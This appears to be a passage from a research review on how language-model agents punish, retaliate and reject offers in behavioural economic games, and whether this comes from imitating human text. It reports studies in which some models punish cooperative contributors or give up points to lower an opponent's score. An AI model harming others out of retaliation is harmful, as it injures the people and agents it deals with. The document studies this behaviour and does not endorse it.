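In a group, punishment is useful if it makes others contribute. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) had groups of four agents play the public goods game under Herrmann and colleagues' rules. The agents ran on open models from the Qwen 2.5 family, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). The first two columns of figures give average contributions in the last round, out of 20 tokens. The last column gives how much more punishment an agent received for each extra token it contributed.

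| Model size (billions) | No punishment | With punishment | Extra punishment per token contributed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 9.8 | 9.5 | 0.07 |
| 1.5 | 13.0 | 10.8 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 9.1 | −0.01 |
| 7 | 15.6 | 13.6 | 0.54 |
| 14 | 12.5 | 10.3 | 0.41 |
| 32 | 8.0 | 7.5 | −0.25 |

The option to punish lowered contributions slightly at every size. Teo contrasts this with human experiments in which the option raised contributions by about 12 tokens. Those groups were unusually cooperative, though. In Herrmann and colleagues' study, average contributions also fell slightly in Athens, Riyadh and Muscat.

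At three of the six sizes, agents that contributed more received more punishment. Antisocial punishment among people often looks like revenge, but these agents did not punish more after being punished. They may not have known they had been punished, because the punishment prompt that Teo reproduces lists each member's contribution that round but not the punishment in earlier rounds. Teo also warns that the pattern of who was punished changed with the wording, and that the software recorded any reply it couldn't read as no punishment.

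AI agents that can both reward and punish usually reward more often than they punish. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) let seven agents choose in each of 15 rounds between a group with sanctions and one without. In the group with sanctions, a member could spend a token to give another member one token or to take away three. In the human experiment on which they based the game, people punished 1.66 times for every reward. The models punished between 0 and 0.88 times for every reward.

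Llama-3.3-70B used almost no punishment, yet it contributed 18.7 tokens out of 20 on average, about the same as people. Models that reason before answering contributed less, and o1-mini averaged only 5.4 tokens. When giving their reasons, agents whose cooperation declined often wrote that contributing nothing would maximise their own earnings.

Liu and colleagues also tested o3-mini. In their experiment, the model was an observer who could only punish or accept, and it punished far more than people do. Here it could also reward, and it rewarded more often than it punished. The two games differ in many other ways, so the option to reward may not explain the difference. Still, either result alone would have been a poor guide to how punitive the model is. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also ran some versions only once, including the o3-mini setting with the most punishment.

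Some models appear to harm an opponent at their own expense. *neuralFOMO* (2025) reports a game in which Qwen-3-30B gave up four points to lower an opponent's score. The model had been choosing the cooperative option until the opponent made an aggressive move, so this looks more like retaliation than spite, which is what the paper calls it. We can't tell from a single exchange how common this behavior is.

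### Rejecting offers and inducing anger

Ultimatum games offer a cleaner test, because an experimenter can change how many points a responder gets for rejecting an offer. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, gave twelve open models a fixed series of offers between 10 and 50 points out of 100. The models played both the usual game and a version in which a responder who rejects gets 40 points instead of nothing, so rejecting an offer of 30 earns 10 more points than accepting it.

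In the altered version, a responder earns the most by rejecting every offer below 40. Only one model put its threshold there, and it was the only one specially trained in reasoning. Two others moved their thresholds part of the way, two moved them in the wrong direction, and three had no clear threshold in either version. One model rejected low offers only in the altered version, and its threshold was typical of people rather than the one that would earn it the most. Bin Tareaf also found that reversing the order of the two listed actions in a prisoner's dilemma cut one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points. A model this sensitive to presentation is unlikely to have a stable commitment to punish.

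In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tried to induce emotions directly, both by telling a model what it felt and by changing its internal activity in a direction associated with an emotion. Their main model, Qwen3-4B, rejected more unfair offers when they induced sadness or disgust, and recommended harsher punishments in legal cases when they induced anger. People show the same tendencies.

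Telling the model what it felt often had an exaggerated effect. In a separate gambling task, a model told it was mildly afraid never gambled. Tak and colleagues think such a model may be reasoning about how an emotion ought to affect a choice. Changing the model's internal activity had smaller and less reliable effects, but the pattern of effects looked more human.

In *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents*, Lin, Du and colleagues (2026) applied internal changes to many small models in seven kinds of game. Some models shifted in the direction that research on people predicts, most clearly as responders in the ultimatum game. The Gemma models' decisions changed a good deal, but not consistently in the direction seen in people. Models usually shifted more when they wrote out their reasoning first, so longer reasoning doesn't seem to work like the ten-minute wait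 that calmed human responders in Maastricht.

Lin and colleagues also made random internal changes of the same kind. These shifted decisions about as much on average as the emotional changes did, but without the slight tendency in the human direction. Much of the apparent effect of emotion in these models may therefore be a general effect of disturbing them.

### What copying people would explain

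Language models first learn by predicting text that people wrote. That text includes many stories in which someone is treated unfairly, gets angry and retaliates, as well as descriptions of the ultimatum game and its usual results. A model trained on this text could reproduce most of the findings above, even if punishing had never benefited it in training.

In a story about injustice, the outrage usually matters more than exactly how much the avenger loses by taking revenge, which would explain why models give that loss so little weight. A character who has just said that he is furious is more likely to punish, so asking a model to report its emotions should make it punish more. Training text also includes research on sadness and rejection, so a model told that it is sad could behave as that research describes.

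Copying would also explain why models often start like people and then diverge from them. In Bin Tareaf's public goods game, eight of eleven models contributed close to the human average in the first round, but none matched human contributions at the end. In Teo's game without punishment, human contributions fell by about 0.9 tokens a round, while the models' stayed level or rose. Teo concludes that the models recall a typical answer for a type of game and stick to it. If so, adding a punishment stage could have little effect on what they contribute.

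The preference for rewards is harder to explain by copying alone, because people in the original experiment mostly punished. Later training to be helpful could explain it. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) gives some evidence that models do not copy people faithfully. People who explained a whistleblower's behaviour mentioned a wish to harm, get back at or embarrass colleagues in 8.5% to 16.3% of their answers, depending on the scenario. Gemma 4 12B did so in at most 1%, but it readily mentioned such motives once the scenario included a reason for them. An unfair split may provide the same kind of cue.

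This explanation is too flexible. Human text contains both revenge and forgiveness, so copying it could be used to explain a model that punishes too much or one that hardly punishes at all. The explanation does predict that behaviour will depend more on how a situation is described than on its payoffs. Bin Tareaf's altered ultimatum game supports this prediction for most of the models, but not for the one trained in reasoning.

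The commitment theory is still relevant if an AI system learns to punish by copying people. If human anger evolved to make threats credible, a system that copies angry people acquires the behaviour without the selection that produced it. Others might then be deterred from cheating it, provided they knew what it would do. They would be responding to its behaviour, whatever the origin of that behaviour.

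### Telling the routes apart

All of these experiments test finished models. To find out why a system punishes, researchers would have to vary the training. They could start with small networks that have never seen human text and train them as second movers in the deterrence game, against first movers that also learn. The table lists predictions for each route, inferred from the mechanisms.

| Route | Change in training that should stop the punishment | Sign to look for afterwards |
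| --- | --- | --- |
| Commitment | Hide each second mover's disposition from first movers | Punishes grabs but ignores money the first mover got by luck |
| Reward for beating others | Score each system only on its own earnings | Destroys a rival's money however she got it |
| Imitation | Remove retaliation from the human examples | Changes its behaviour with the story, even if the payoffs stay the same |
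| Faulty generalisation | Add cases in which punishing brings no later benefit | Punishes where a case merely resembles one in which punishing used to help |

The most informative experiment would vary how often first movers can recognise a vengeful second mover. If commitment explains the punishment, rare punishers should start to spread once first movers recognise them about 23% of the time, and that threshold should rise if accepting a grab becomes more profitable. If the punishment instead comes from a reward for beating others, it should appear even when recognition is impossible. Researchers would also have to compare whole systems by their average earnings, because training that reinforces single choices would remove punishment that lowers the punisher's earnings, whether or not first movers could recognise punishers.

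Varying how often first movers grab by accident during training would test for hidden harshness. Systems that never encountered an accidental grab should differ widely in how long they punish one, while those that encountered many should stop sooner if punishing does them a lot of harm too.

Language models are harder to test this way because they have already been trained on text about revenge. Researchers could instead train identical copies of one model under different conditions and measure how much each copy's punishing changes. They would need to change the names, the story and the order of the options between training and testing, so that a copy couldn't succeed by relying on memorized descriptions of what people usually do.
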